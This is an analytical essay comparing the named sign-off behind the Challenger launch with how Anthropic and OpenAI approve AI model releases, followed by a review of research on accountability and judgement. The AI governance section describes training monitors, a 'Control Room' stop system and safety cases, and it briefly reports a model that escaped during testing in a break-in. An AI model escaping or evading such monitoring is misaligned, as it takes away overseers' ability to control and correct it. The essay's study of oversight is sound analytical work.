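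These accounts are mostly compatible. McDonald said only that he thought signing was his job, never that NASA had asked him by name, so Mulloy could have been right that nobody asked and McDonald could have been right that he refused. The press version is the weakest of the three because the man it described denied it under oath, and because a supervisor can sign in someone's place without overruling him.

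McDonald is best known for telling the NASA managers at Kennedy that if anything went wrong with the launch, he wouldn't want to be the person who had to explain to a board of inquiry why they had flown the shuttle outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. Nobody answered him. He still believed the motor's limit was 40 degrees, but Mulloy told him that figure applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be about 55. McDonald thought this was absurd, because that much propellant would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold, whatever happened to the rubber.

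How much the remark can explain about his refusal depends on when he made it. His testimony on 14 February and the main text of the Commission's report place it during the caucus, before anyone had asked for a signature. His testimony on 25 February and the report's chronology place it after Thiokol had reversed itself, in which case he had already refused when he mentioned an inquiry, though he may have been thinking about one earlier. But when the Commission asked about his refusal, he said instead that the decision belonged to the engineers who had the data and understood the problem best. Fear of an inquiry probably strengthened a refusal he had other grounds for.

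He kept arguing after the call. He said that even if the O-rings weren't reason enough to stop the launch, the ships meant to recover the boosters were fighting 30-foot seas, and there would be ice on the pad. He thought any launch director should cancel for the three reasons together. The NASA managers told him these were not his concerns, but that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

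Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich at about 11:30. McDonald missed the start of the conversation because he was at the far end of the building, waiting for Kilminster's page to arrive by fax. When he got back, they were talking about the recovery ships, and he wrongly assumed that they had already discussed the O-rings. Mulloy told Aldrich that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes and some other hardware, worth roughly a million dollars by McDonald's recollection, and Aldrich decided to proceed.

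The programme manager heard about the parachutes that night but not about the seals, which Mulloy explained by the launch commit criteria. These required him to discuss bad weather in the recovery area, although it couldn't stop a launch by itself. They contained nothing about the temperature of the joints, so there was no violation to report and no waiver to request. He also considered the O-rings a matter for his own level of management, and one that Thiokol and Marshall had settled.

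McDonald's refusal had no visible effect on the launch. Kilminster signed the page, and nothing on it showed that the company's representative at Kennedy had declined to sign. McDonald had also made his strongest objections only to a handful of people in one room. On the shared line he had only commented on the data, and he told the Commission that he had never said outright that he opposed the launch. He didn't telephone Aldrich, Moore or Lucas. He said he had been "absolutely positive" that the matter would reach them, because that was how the process worked.

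### The next morning

Lucas arrived at the launch control centre at about five in the morning and asked what had come of the previous evening's problem. Mulloy and Reinartz told him that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold, but that Thiokol and Marshall had discussed it and now agreed there was no problem. They showed him Kilminster's page. Lucas also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53 degrees.

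Rogers asked Lucas whether that had not been enough to take to Moore or Aldrich. Lucas said no, because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be significant. Reinartz, who reported to Aldrich on the programme, had also told him that the two organisations were unanimous, and Lucas himself was not in that line of reporting. He said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

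It is hard to tell how much the signature mattered to him. Reinartz's assurance might have satisfied him without it, and he had some reason, when explaining himself to the Commission, to mention a document someone else had signed. The page contained Thiokol's conclusion but nothing about who disagreed. When he described it to the Commission, he was vague about its contents but definite about who had signed it.

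General Kutyna asked Mulloy why he hadn't taken the dispute higher. Kutyna said that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot. Mulloy replied that he had told Lucas, but then agreed that Lucas was not in the launch decision chain. Reinartz was in that chain, and Aldrich and Moore were next above him.

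At eight o'clock Lovingood told Marshall's deputy director, Jack Lee, that Thiokol had first advised against launching and then reversed itself, and was putting its recommendation in writing. The Mission Management Team met an hour later and discussed the ice but apparently not the O-rings, and Challenger lifted off at 11:38.

Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and Kennedy's director, identified in the testimony as Mr Smith, told Rogers that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who decided on the launch would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. It said the facts they had missed included the history of the joint, Thiokol's first written recommendation, and the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers changed position. In its findings, the Commission said slightly more cautiously that the launch might well not have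 taken place when it did if the readiness reviews had clearly stated the doubts held by most of Thiokol's engineers and at least some of Marshall's. Nobody can be certain of this, because the witnesses who said they would have stopped the launch were speaking after seven people had died. But Hardy had said the night before the launch that he wouldn't go ahead against Thiokol's advice, which makes the Commission's judgement easier to believe.

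People who favour named sign-off can point to McDonald. He imagined having to explain to an inquiry why they had flown outside the motor's qualification, a more searching question than anything in the paperwork. He faced a real inquiry within two weeks, when he stood up in a closed session of the Commission on 10 February and told it about the discussion of the cold before the launch.

Kilminster's signature supports the opposite view. The managers had already agreed on the reversal, and he had read it out, before he signed, so the signature didn't cause it. But it turned an argument among more than 30 people into one company's written position. Mulloy and Reinartz could show that to their director at five in the morning, and he then gave it as a reason to leave the matter alone. Kilminster could expect to face the same board of inquiry as McDonald, and he would have more to explain because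 his name was on both the January certificates and the telefax. Yet he agreed to sign, an hour after telling NASA that he couldn't recommend the launch.

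## Who approves an AI release under company frameworks

Joseph Kilminster's name was on the telefax, so the Commission knew whom to question about it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules identify the people who approve a model only by job title. At both companies, the chief executive acts at or near the end of the approval process. Anthropic also requires approval from its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), while OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone after hearing from advisers.

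### What Anthropic's executives approve

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out how the company approves a Risk Report. The company's experts write a draft, and colleagues check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

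Whoever approves a Risk Report approves an assessment of every model that Anthropic offers to the public and some that only its staff use. For each model, the report must give evidence of what the model can do and how it behaves, describe the safeguards, and assess the risk that remains from each kind of threat. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Its scope is closer to Moore's directive for the whole shuttle than to Kilminster's certificate for the boosters.

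After approving the report, the two executives send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the internal feedback. An Anthropic director should therefore receive any written objections, whereas Lucas read Kilminster's conclusion without the engineers' objections. At least 200 employees also get the complete report, which makes it harder for the drafters to leave out an awkward result. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive, but those staff still get a version with few redactions.

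The directors and trustees can question the decision and push for a reversal, but the executives don't have to wait for their answer.

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge the risk from it. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that too much is missing. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives will normally have made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust begin theirs,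 which would help most in the unusual cases where it needs their consent.

### Releases between reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule independent of its model releases, so a report does not certify a particular release. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model used only by staff could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by sabotaging work or by automating research.

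The policy requires two-person approval for the Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. It doesn't specify whether the separate analyses go through the same steps. A release between reports seems to be covered mainly by another clause, which lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the RSO's duties. The policy doesn't define "relevant" or require a signed document for each release, whereas NASA collected new certificates for every shuttle flight.

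The shuttle's history also gives some reason to prefer Anthropic's schedule. The booster project's reports on O-ring erosion shrank from one review to the next, and release certificates could likewise become perfunctory at a company that updates its models often. A report every few months gives people time to consider all the models together, including how one might affect the risks of another. But a periodic report can't replace a decision about a particular model on a particular day, and the policy gives outsiders less detail about how Anthropic makes those decisions.

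Each Anthropic Risk Report has to cover any decision since the previous report to let staff use a powerful new model, explain how the company made the decision, and discuss whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This review could catch a bad habit before it causes an accident, but its value depends on how willing the drafters are to criticize the RSO and the chief executive, who will approve the text.

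### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Besides approving reports, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, checks major contracts against it, oversees how the company carries it out (including whether the work has enough resources), and handles reports of possible violations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was the first RSO, and Jared Kaplan, another founder, took over in October 2024. Neither the policy nor the change log on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) names the holder of the post.

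The power to interpret the policy matters most when a case for going ahead relies on the risk from competitors. The board and the trust have to consent only if that argument "plays a major role". The policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does, so the RSO probably would, and would then be deciding whether their own approval is enough. The board and the trust have some protection against this, because the Risk Report has to explain how a comparison with competitors affected the assessment if Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies even partly on that comparison. A trustee who thought the comparison played a major role could then object, though the executives would already have approved the report.

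The RSO's role in handling complaints creates a more obvious conflict, which the policy addresses directly. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on these reports, including unfounded ones.

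A channel like this gives a worried employee a way around the managers who made the decision. McDonald and Boisjoly might not have been able to use one for the O-rings, because the managers had broken no rule that either man could point to. An Anthropic researcher who thinks the RSO followed the proper process but accepted a bad argument is in a similar position. Their best option is to put the disagreement in the internal feedback on the draft, because it goes to the board and the trust.

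Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether the decisions were good, so reviewers with the same remit might well have passed the Challenger launch.

### How the approvers' question changed

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and replaced it in October 2024. The 2024 version introduced Capability Reports, on whether a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, and Safeguards Reports, on whether the protections were good enough. It expanded the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties and added criticism from inside the company and advice from outside experts. It dropped the idea of having the board approve the tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Two revisions in 2025 adjusted the thresholds and narrowed a security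 standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Until it rewrote its framework in February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new framework therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

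This made the approvers' decision harder. Under the older policy, they decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the required safeguards were in place. Now they have to judge whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risk. When there are fewer fixed limits like NASA's limit on crosswinds, an approver has to rely more on persuasion.

Even before Anthropic replaced its older rule, approvers were already using judgement to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

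In October 2024 Anthropic also published a list of its own lapses during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the rules required an update. Anthropic thought all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and the three-day delay does seem minor.

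After these lapses, Anthropic made its practice stricter by systematically tracking missing test techniques. But it also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, and replaced the numerical safety margin with a more general requirement because it didn't think the science could support a precise figure. Both reasons are plausible, but Mulloy also had reasons each time he waived the O-ring constraint, so it matters who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO, who have to apply the policy, also propose changes to it, but they can't loosen it without approval from the board, which consults the trust first.

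### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI built its system around advice to the chief executive. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the first version, which the company introduced in December 2023, shortly after a leadership crisis. A Preparedness Team tested the models, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the team's work and recommended what to do. The chief executive appointed the group's members for a year at a time and could override their recommendations. The board of directors was at the top of the hierarchy.

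The 2025 framework kept most of this and gave the SAG two reports to review. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), one assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the other describes the safeguards and how well they work. The SAG uses both to estimate the remaining risk, then recommends either approving the deployment or asking for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

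An objection from the SAG stops a release only if the chief executive or the delegate accepts it. Thiokol's advice had the same limit until Hardy said he wouldn't launch against it. A chief executive could make the same promise about the SAG, and would have to explain to the committee any decision to overrule it. The group might therefore have considerable influence in practice, but the framework doesn't guarantee it any, and members who depend on the chief executive for their seats may find it harder to keep objecting.

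The committee's power to oversee is less clearly defined than a right to approve. A board can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's briefly did in November 2023, so it can stop a release as a last resort. But dismissal is an extreme response to a problem with one model, and directors can use it only if they learn of the problem in time.

The two companies treat competition differently. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It has also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention an additional approver for this step. Anthropic asks the board and the trust to consent when a similar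 argument plays a major role. Anthropic's rule seems harder to get around because its executives can't supply that consent themselves.

The SAG also needs someone to produce the assessments it reviews. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the SAG would depend on people elsewhere in the company for the tests. The tests wouldn't necessarily be worse, but it would be harder to tell who vouches for them.

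### OpenAI's rewrite of its rules

OpenAI published several documents about its safety process in 2026, and none put a new person in charge of approving releases. The first was the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

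Under OpenAI's new framework, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This wording leaves out who approves the model. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. For models sold in the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks.

The framework is more useful on documentation. OpenAI must record why it considers the risks acceptable, taking account of the SAG's recommendations, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. Kilminster's telefax included no such conditions. If he had been required to state the temperature below which his argument failed, he would have had to answer the question McDonald asked that afternoon. For models covered by European law, OpenAI must also update a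 model's report if it has good reason to think that its basis for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reported that the company believed the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

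The break-in exposed a weakness in any system that focuses on release. It happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the model, so even a careful release sign-off would have come too late to help. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

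OpenAI responded by requiring new monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for all models at least as capable as the earlier model Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had been applying it since 7 August whenever Astra used tools. The requirement works more like a launch commit criterion than a sign-off, because it applies to every such training run whether or not anyone is worried about that model.

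In September OpenAI proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an aspiration because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve, and it was still writing the framework that would turn the practice into rules.

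By November, OpenAI had put at least part of the idea into use by installing Control Room, a central system to track and stop work by its models, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research task has a unique identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. Any task in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out steps by itself, must have an approved safety case. A second model monitors the training of frontier models and can trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds.

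If Control Room fails, or an attacker interferes with it, it blocks all requests until it is working again. That rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, by contrast, silence counted as a "go". But Control Room can only check that an approved safety case exists, so a task with a bad one would still run. OpenAI probably also runs far too many of these tasks for its chief executive to approve each one, which would leave most of the approvals to people much further down the company.

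The SAG's role looks less certain in the last of the year's documents. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that its determinations about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. In the 2025 announcement, it had described the group's review as an ordinary step before a decision. The softer wording may only reflect the November post's wider subject, which includes research, where many small decisions would never need to reach senior advisers. It could also mean that OpenAI can now choose whether to consult them on larger decisions.

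OpenAI's rewritten framework should settle who approves a release, but the company doesn't appear to have published it as of mid-November 2026. Until it does, the 2025 version is the best public guide.

### The two systems compared

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (2025 framework, with the 2026 additions) |
|---|---|---|
| Document behind the decision | Risk Report, every three to six months | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report, plus a written justification for accepting the risk |
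| Who drafts or recommends | Internal experts draft and colleagues criticise | The SAG reviews the reports and recommends |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a delegate |
| What the board does | It hears after approval, as does the trust | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees |
| Who else must consent | The board and the trust, if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks | No one |
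| How the rules identify the approver | By post | By post, or as "leadership" |

Other developers have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability provisions in 12 policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Such provisions are common, but a policy's inclusion on the list reveals little about who can refuse a release. Anthropic and OpenAI are both listed, for example, but only one of them requires a second executive to agree.

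### The record of actual decisions

The companies use "we" and "our" to announce their most important safety decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic called its finding on Claude Opus 4.6 "our determination". On 1 September OpenAI wrote "We now believe" when it announced Astra's rating, and in November it used "we" again to explain why it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These statements give a date and a conclusion, but they attribute the decision to the company as a whole.

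Outsiders can infer a little more from the rules. If Anthropic followed its policy, the chief executive and the RSO approved every Risk Report published under it. Outsiders can't infer when they approved it, what words they used, or whether either of them hesitated, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish those details. The inference is weaker for OpenAI because its chief executive can delegate the decision and the public rules don't identify the delegate.

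Both companies may well keep signed approvals in their files. The public learned what Kilminster had signed because a presidential commission investigating seven deaths published the page. A similar inquiry into an AI company might find equally detailed records. For now, Anthropic's board and trust know who the RSO is and can ask that person to explain a decision, but members of the public have to ask the company.

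## Whether expecting to answer for a decision sharpens it

Anthropic's directors can ask the Responsible Scaling Officer to explain a decision. People who favour named sign-off expect someone to decide better when they know they may have to explain their decision. Their argument has three premises: a person who signs expects to face questions, expecting questions makes people think more carefully, and careful thought makes them better at telling safe launches or releases from unsafe ones.

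The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, Joseph Kilminster could have foreseen an inquiry and thought no harder about the O-rings, or thought hard about them and still reached the wrong answer.

### Caution and discrimination

A manager can refuse more unsafe launches without getting better at telling them from safe ones. Suppose he decides on 100 launches, 10 of them unsafe. When he doesn't have to sign, he refuses 6 of the 10 unsafe launches and 18 of the 90 safe ones. When he signs, he refuses 8 unsafe launches and 36 safe ones. A supporter of signatures could reasonably point out that two fewer unsafe launches go ahead, but he also stops twice as many safe ones. He could have got the same result just by being more cautious.

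Psychologists measure the difference with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Suppose each launch gives the manager an impression of danger that he could mark on a scale. Unsafe launches tend to give stronger impressions than safe ones, but impressions vary within each group, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The statistic d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, a common measure of spread. If d′ is zero, he can't tell safe launches from unsafe ones. He refuses any launch whose impression of danger is above some cut-off, and he can move the cut-off without moving the curves.

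To calculate d′, a researcher converts the two refusal rates into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracts the position for safe launches from the position for unsafe ones. Without a signature, the manager refuses 60 per cent of the unsafe launches and 20 per cent of the safe ones. Those rates convert to 0.25 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. When he signs, he refuses 80 and 40 per cent, which convert to 0.84 and −0.25, and d′ is still about 1.1. He has lowered his cut-off for refusing by about 0.6 of a standard deviation but is no better at telling unsafe launches from safe ones. If he had refused 80 per cent of the unsafe launches and still 20 per cent of the safe ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.7, showing that his judgement had improved.

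| | Unsafe launches refused (of 10) | Safe launches refused (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without signing | 6 | 18 | 78 | 1.1 |
| Signing, and more cautious | 8 | 36 | 62 | 1.1 |
| Signing, and sharper | 8 | 18 | 80 | 1.7 |

The more cautious manager postpones 18 safe launches to prevent 2 unsafe ones. NASA might well accept that trade for a crewed vehicle, because it can fly the postponed missions later. But it could get much the same caution from a stricter written limit, like the one on crosswinds, which doesn't require a named person to sign off.

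Signing for a decision may not make people more likely to refuse. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people about a drug that would help many patients and harm some. People tolerated the risk more readily if the drug was already on sale, and expecting to justify the decision strengthened this preference for the status quo. At Thiokol in January 1986, the established course was to fly, so a manager there could have found "go" easier to defend.

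Nobody can calculate d′ for the people who approve real launches. When a manager cancels a launch, no one learns whether it would have failed. Disasters are also too rare for a reliable estimate. Even in the example, the difference between refusing 6 of 10 unsafe launches and refusing 8 could easily be luck. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from experiments, where researchers know the right answers or can wait for them.

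### What a signature does by itself

In a typical experiment on accountability, a researcher tells participants outright that they will have to justify their answers, usually within the hour. Signing a certificate is a much weaker warning that the signer will have to explain the decision. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and once a flight had landed safely, its signers had little reason to expect an outsider to review the booster paperwork.

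For several years, some researchers thought that signing a form could change behaviour even if no one asked questions afterwards. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues published a paper claiming that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their own earnings. The paper reported that 37 per cent of those who signed at the top overclaimed, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. It also reported that, in a field experiment with about 13,500 customers of a car insurer, those who signed first declared about 10 per cent more miles. Drivers who declare more miles may pay more, so these customers seemed to be honest even when it was against their interests. Government agencies began moving the signature line to the top of their forms.

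In 2020 all five of the original researchers published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* with Kristal and Whillans. They found no effect of signing first in five variations on the study, with 4,559 participants, or in a direct repeat of the laboratory experiment, with 1,235. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different odometer readings before anyone signed, which shouldn't have happened if the insurer had assigned the forms at random.

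In August 2021 the research-checking blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The miles driven, for example, were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with no values above that, a pattern that real drivers don't produce. The journal retracted the paper the following month. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the data from one of the laboratory experiments.

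The retraction removes the best-known evidence that the act of signing itself has an effect. It doesn't prove that signatures are useless, because the main comparison was between signing at the top and at the bottom of a form, not between signing and leaving it unsigned. Even the original claim was about honesty, not judgement, and a manager who sincerely believes a bad argument can sign it honestly in either place.

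### When people expect questions

There is better evidence that people think harder when they know someone will question them, but the effect depends on many conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) is a review of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes matters worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to criticise their own thinking if they learn that they will have to answer for a judgement before they form any opinion. They should also be answering to an audience whose views they don't know, and that is reasonably well informed, cares about accuracy and how they reached the judgement, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

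Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this work, wrote in Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't benefit judgement or choice, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. For these to work, he added, people must respect the audience and must not feel under pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

The condition about unknown views matters because when people know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to prepare is to agree with it. Otherwise, they have to imagine objections from several directions, some of which may turn out to be good.

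Expecting to answer for a decision helps more when people know about it before they make up their minds, because afterward they tend to use the extra effort to defend themselves. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), participants read other people's answers to a personality test and then predicted how those people would behave. Some learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned this only afterward, and some never had to justify them. Those who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had a better sense of how confident to be than either of the other groups.

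A hostile audience can make decision-makers more defensive. Fox and Staw (1979) put people in charge of a failing policy. Those who had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board of directors committed the most further resources to it. This suggests that a tougher board is not always a better check on a chief executive.

Most of this research used volunteers with no career at stake. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) is more useful here because its participants were account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes stressed what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to instead of the most accurate information. I would give this result more weight than its age and the artificial meeting might suggest, because each participant had a real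 constituency with known tastes, as most executives do.

### Whether harder thinking gives better answers

Extra thought can also go into irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to make predictions from a few useful facts mixed with irrelevant ones. Participants who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant facts more weight than participants who didn't, apparently because they tried to use everything they were given. A launch manager who reads every page of a thick file could make the same mistake.

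Hall (2015) lists other bad effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including more stereotyping by age, wasted resources and flawed performance reviews.

Psychologists long thought that accountability would improve decisions if it was the right kind. People answer for how they reached a decision under process accountability, and for how it turned out under outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who had people judge the attitudes of others, compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without guiding him on how to swing.

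Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop people from putting more money into failing investments. The three that worked best were judging people on their decision process instead of the outcome, making bad results less threatening, and setting minimum targets in advance, so that missing one would lead to a change of policy. A minimum target works much like a launch commit criterion.

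The result about process has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records one failed attempt to replicate it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. The team followed the original materials and procedure as closely as it could and found no effect. It also found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability.

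Some of the same researchers also studied loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain. A 2009 experiment had suggested that accountability reduces it, but Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, again found no effect of either process or outcome accountability in their first two experiments.

The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three studies in which people judged cases from several clues. People judged better under process accountability than under outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. The O-ring problem was closer to the second kind of task, because the danger of a slow ring depended on how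 fast the joint opened. Even the benefit in simple tasks is uncertain, because *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports the result stated in its title.

### Two experiments closer to the work of an approver

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that was usually right. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended an action that the other instruments contradicted. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong recommendations.

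The finding that accountable participants missed fewer problems and also acted on fewer false alarms is probably the best experimental support for the claim that accountability sharpens judgement. If they had only become more cautious, they would have missed fewer problems but acted on more false alarms. The drop in both kinds of error suggests that they were checking the instruments.

Professional pilots didn't show the same benefit. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through similar scenarios in *Automation bias*, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did better, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. If so, an organisation would gain more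 from choosing conscientious people to sign off than from requiring sign-off.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed people for ten months instead of a single session. They recruited 1,850 volunteers for a forecasting tournament with 137 questions about world affairs, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. The researchers gave everyone in the main experiment the same 90-minute training course, then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both equally. The reasoning score combined other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations with measures of effort, such as how often someone updated a forecast.

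They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). A forecaster who gives a 75 per cent chance to something that then happens scores 0.125.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 |
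| Reasoning | 0.33 |

The people judged on results therefore did best, contrary to the older advice, and their lead grew over the season. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller, and on one of the two measures of accuracy, the accuracy and reasoning groups did not clearly differ overall. However, the people judged on their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations they saw from that group, compared with 8.2 per cent from the accuracy group, and the changes usually improved the forecasts.

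Chang and colleagues also compared accountable forecasters with a group who answered to nobody. The unaccountable group scored 0.41 and the accountable group used for comparison scored 0.28, a large gap. But the researchers acknowledged that the groups were not well matched and that they had not assigned people to the unaccountable group at random. That group also had no training, though training made no significant difference in a separate comparison. More seriously, the unaccountable forecasters got no feedback, so some of the gap could come from learning one's scores, which is possible without answering to anyone.

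An overconfident forecaster can also improve their Brier score by moving every estimate towards the middle, without getting better at discriminating between events that will happen and events that won't.

The tournament suited outcome accountability better than launches and AI releases do. Forecasters in the accuracy group received new scores about three times a month, on questions with clear answers, and Chang and colleagues left open whether the benefit would persist with fewer chances to learn. Each shuttle flight also had a clear result, but it was nearly always the same one, and each safe landing after O-ring erosion made the erosion look more acceptable. Until 28 January, every flight launched under Mulloy's waivers had landed safely, so judging the waivers by outcomes alone would have shown no fault in them.

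### Kilminster's audience

Kilminster knew long before January 1986 that he would have to sign the readiness certificates, so he at least had the advance notice that the experiments call for. But Thiokol had already vouched for flights that came back with eroded O-rings. If he had raised the erosion as a reason not to launch, he would also have had to explain why Thiokol had let the earlier flights go ahead.

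The telefax met fewer of the conditions. Kilminster wrote it after the decision, so he could use it only to defend that decision, much like the participants who learned too late that they would have to justify their predictions. He also knew from the teleconference what his audience thought.

Marshall's managers met some of the conditions. They knew the boosters well, had a right to ask questions, and wanted reasons as well as a conclusion. The managers might have sharpened Thiokol's thinking that evening if they had questioned the case for launching just as hard.

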